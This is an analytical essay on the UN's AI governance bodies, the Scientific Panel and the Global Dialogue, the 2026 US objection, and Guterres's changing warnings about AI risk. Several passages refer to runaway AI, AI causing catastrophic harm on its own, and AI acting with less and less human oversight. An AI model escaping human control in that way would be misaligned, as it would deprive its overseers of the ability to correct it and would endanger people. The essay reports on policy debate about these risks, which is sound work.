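Governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Pact is non-binding, as Just Security noted in its review of that week's meetings. In the Compact's section on AI, states committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance within the UN. They left the details for later talks.

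These match the first two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations. The negotiators must have known some of its ideas before the final report came out, because the Compact refers to the body's proposal for a global fund. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel "the direct product" of an Advisory Body recommendation. The idea does seem to have come from that recommendation, though governments decided the Panel's form. The other recommendations had mixed results. Guterres reported on two of them in July 2026 in a speech at the first Global Dialogue, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

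| Advisory Body's recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | States agreed to one meeting a year |
| Exchange for AI standards | In the Compact, states only called on standards organisations to work together |
| Network of training centres | More than 20 states had nominated centres by July 2026 |
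| Global fund | Guterres said in July 2026 that he would "shortly" send the Assembly his recommendations |
| Framework for AI training data | In the Compact, states asked for a UN working group on data governance in general |
| Small AI office in the Secretariat | The UN now has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose name covers more than AI |

The proposals that got furthest cost little and are not binding. The fund needs substantial funding, and nearly two years after the Compact, Guterres was still preparing to ask for it. He told the Geneva meeting that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public investment in poorer countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison.

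### What the Panel and the Dialogue can do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, sets out the rules for both. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also publish briefs on particular themes. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

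The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others that lasts up to two days. Participants compare experience and discuss subjects such as safety, human rights and open-source software, and the co-chairs write a summary. With the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, the co-chairs will hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which is the closest the Dialogue will come to a negotiation.

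Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can license an AI system, inspect one or order anyone to halt one. The Panel also has no right to see companies' internal test results, so its members will have little to assess if the most worrying evidence stays inside the companies. Both are restricted to non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons, although Guterres demanded a ban on them at the Geneva meeting. The Assembly provided no new budget and told Guterres to support both from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions.

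The Assembly can decide whether to continue these arrangements, including the Panel, when it reviews the Compact in its 2027–28 session. The review is also the first fixed occasion for states to consider giving the UN stronger powers, which the Advisory Body had suggested it might need if the risks became more acute.

In one respect, the Panel has a firmer basis than the Advisory Body had. Guterres chose the Advisory Body's members himself, whereas the Assembly appointed the Panel's from a list he recommended. The Assembly also established the Panel, although WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) and the same passage in the Inquirer say that Guterres "established the panel". Member states therefore share responsibility for it. The procedure also gave any government that disliked the Panel a chance to object.

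### The American objection

The United States had let the 2025 AI resolution through. The UN General Assembly's library record reads "Adopted without vote", and the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the European Union welcomed the consensus. The United States could have demanded a vote, as it did at the same meeting on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which it alone voted against.

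The United States objected on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly met to appoint the Panel's members. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

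Uruguay supported the Panel on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, replying that these countries needed a fair part in deciding how to govern AI. The Group of 77 (2026) also said that it had always wanted members to be chosen transparently and on merit. Spain, another supporter, argued that AI makes countries depend on one another and so requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Britain backed the Panel and said it would need trust to be useful, so its members should publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement. Ukraine also backed the Panel but said it abstained because of the Russian nominee's reported links to a state-owned bank.

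The American objection is weak as a description of the Panel, because a group that summarises research and may not prescribe policy cannot regulate or stifle anything. It makes more sense as a worry about what might come next, since Guterres has kept asking for more than the Assembly created. The supporters also did not answer the practical problem it raises, which is that common rules would achieve much less without the US government because several of the leading AI companies are American.

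The size of the vote shows wide acceptance of independent advice, but it does not show support for a body with powers. The Panel's supporters also did not necessarily share the fear behind the Rubicon sentence. China asked the Panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue", and the Group of 77 spoke mostly about development.

The Panel's members have been more willing than the Advisory Body to write about loss of control. The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel, and they appeared with Guterres at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) on 1 July. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, quotes the Panel's warning that AI could do catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users".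 The words "on its own" include runaway AI, which Guterres left out of his 2023 sentence, though "could" is no firmer than his "may".

### Guterres's language after 2023

Guterres does not seem to have used the Rubicon image regularly. It does not appear in the UN's full texts of his September 2025 address to the Assembly and his Geneva speech, and the news reports of his last Assembly address do not quote it. He does reuse other phrases. UN Geneva's *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms* (2024) takes its title from his remarks to the Security Council that December, and he used almost the same words in a later Council debate on AI, according to the United Nations' summary.

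Guterres also leaves out the Rubicon warning when he recalls his record on AI. In Geneva he quoted his 2017 speech on AI, and for 2023 he mentioned only the Advisory Body. In September 2026 he again reminded the Assembly of a warning he had given almost a decade earlier. The 2017 speech makes him look more far-sighted than the 2023 warning does, because few leaders were talking about AI in 2017.

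Guterres did make a habit of calling AI an existential threat. In the 2023 speech he had put "disruptive technologies" in that category without naming AI. A year later, Just Security reports, he told the Assembly of two existential threats, the climate crisis and fast-moving technology, "in particular, artificial intelligence". He returned to the theme on 15 January 2025, at a meeting that the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025) lists as a discussion of his annual report. A news story reposted on the forum group.lt quotes him as naming "out-of-control technology" among four ills that could, at worst, "upend our very existence".

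In his next address to the Assembly, the *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate* on 23 September 2025, Guterres said that "Artificial Intelligence is rewriting human existence in real time". He described tools for mass surveillance and "even mass destruction", and called these technologies "largely ungoverned". But he also told the leaders that the question was "not how to stop it, but how to steer it", which assumes that steering is still possible.

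Over the following months he spoke more about who controls the technology. Global Issues' *UN chief warns of a world in chaos* (2026) quotes him as saying in January that he wanted to ensure that "humanity steers technology, not the other way around". In *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026), delivered in New Delhi in February, Guterres said that AI's future could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires".

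Guterres came closest to repeating the Rubicon image in Geneva on 6 July 2026, when he told an audience of governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed" (L'Orient Today, *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future*, 2026). He also told them that AI was advancing "at runaway speed" and that existing institutions were built for machines that follow commands, not for "machines that decide".

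This keeps the idea of irreversibility but drops the reference to Caesar. It is also a little more informative than the original, because the sentence before it suggests that the boundary lies where people hand decisions to machines. Later in the speech, he said humans must make the high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, and the decision to take a life. He did not say whether these were the lines he meant.

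Guterres ended the Geneva speech on a hopeful note. He said that we "may be the last generation" able to set the terms for living with machines, but that the door was still open and 193 nations were walking through it together. That was a generous description, since the United States had called the Dialogue an overreach five months before. Eleven days later in Shanghai, according to Global Issues' *Guterres*, he described AI as humanity's greatest opportunity of the century and said that it could also become "one of its greatest risks". He balanced promise and danger much as he had in 2023.

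On 16 September 2026 Guterres told reporters that the world faced "three existential threats". Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a UN News story, lists them as runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. The Otago Daily Times' *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* linked his alarm to President Trump, who had just made light of the danger. Trump may have influenced the timing, but Guterres had been using the "existential" label for AI since 2024. He also uses the word loosely, since he applies it to inequality, which can ruin societies but which few people expect to end the human species. Using the word therefore does not by itself commit him to believing that AI might do so.

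Guterres gave nearly half of the briefing to AI. He said that voluntary pauses in development would not work if only a few countries took part. Pauses were a new subject for him. A year earlier, he had said that the question was not how to stop AI.

He went further in his last address to the Assembly, on 22 September, three months before the end of his term. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, a Reuters report, quotes him as asking leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". He wanted the leading countries to share information about new safety risks and cooperate on testing, and states to work towards a multilateral framework for managing those risks. Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*, adds that independent oversight would back the framework. These proposals partly brought back the international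 monitoring he had left out of the Rubicon speech.

ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026) again lists runaway AI among the existential threats in this address. According to Moyo's report, Guterres also told the Assembly that "the danger is technology without accountability", and he compared the task with the Cold War, when rival powers set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and prevent catastrophe. The comparison implies that governments can manage the danger of AI even if they distrust one another, which is more hopeful than "more danger than we can control". Trump gave priority to the race, saying at the same session that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that his country would encourage the technology while monitoring possible risks.

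By 2026, Guterres was hedging only some of his claims about AI. He stated as fact that it was advancing faster than the people who build it can keep up with and that some steps are irreversible, and he called AI an existential threat. He was as careful as before about whether the worst will happen, saying "may be the last generation" in Geneva and "could" in Shanghai. He never gave a probability or said that anyone had crossed the Rubicon.

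### Human control in 2026

The Panel's work also bears on the phrase "more danger than we can control". UNRIC quotes the Panel's finding that AI is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". Moyo reports that, shortly before the September debate, the Panel released a brief on AI safety and the risks of losing human control. Guterres, summarising the science in Geneva, said that AI systems were making choices "with less and less human oversight".

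These statements describe weakening control, which makes the 2023 warning more plausible, but they do not establish an irreversible crossing. People who have relaxed their oversight of a system can tighten it again, and governments that have fallen behind may still catch up. The Panel's warning concerns a catastrophe that AI could cause but has not caused.
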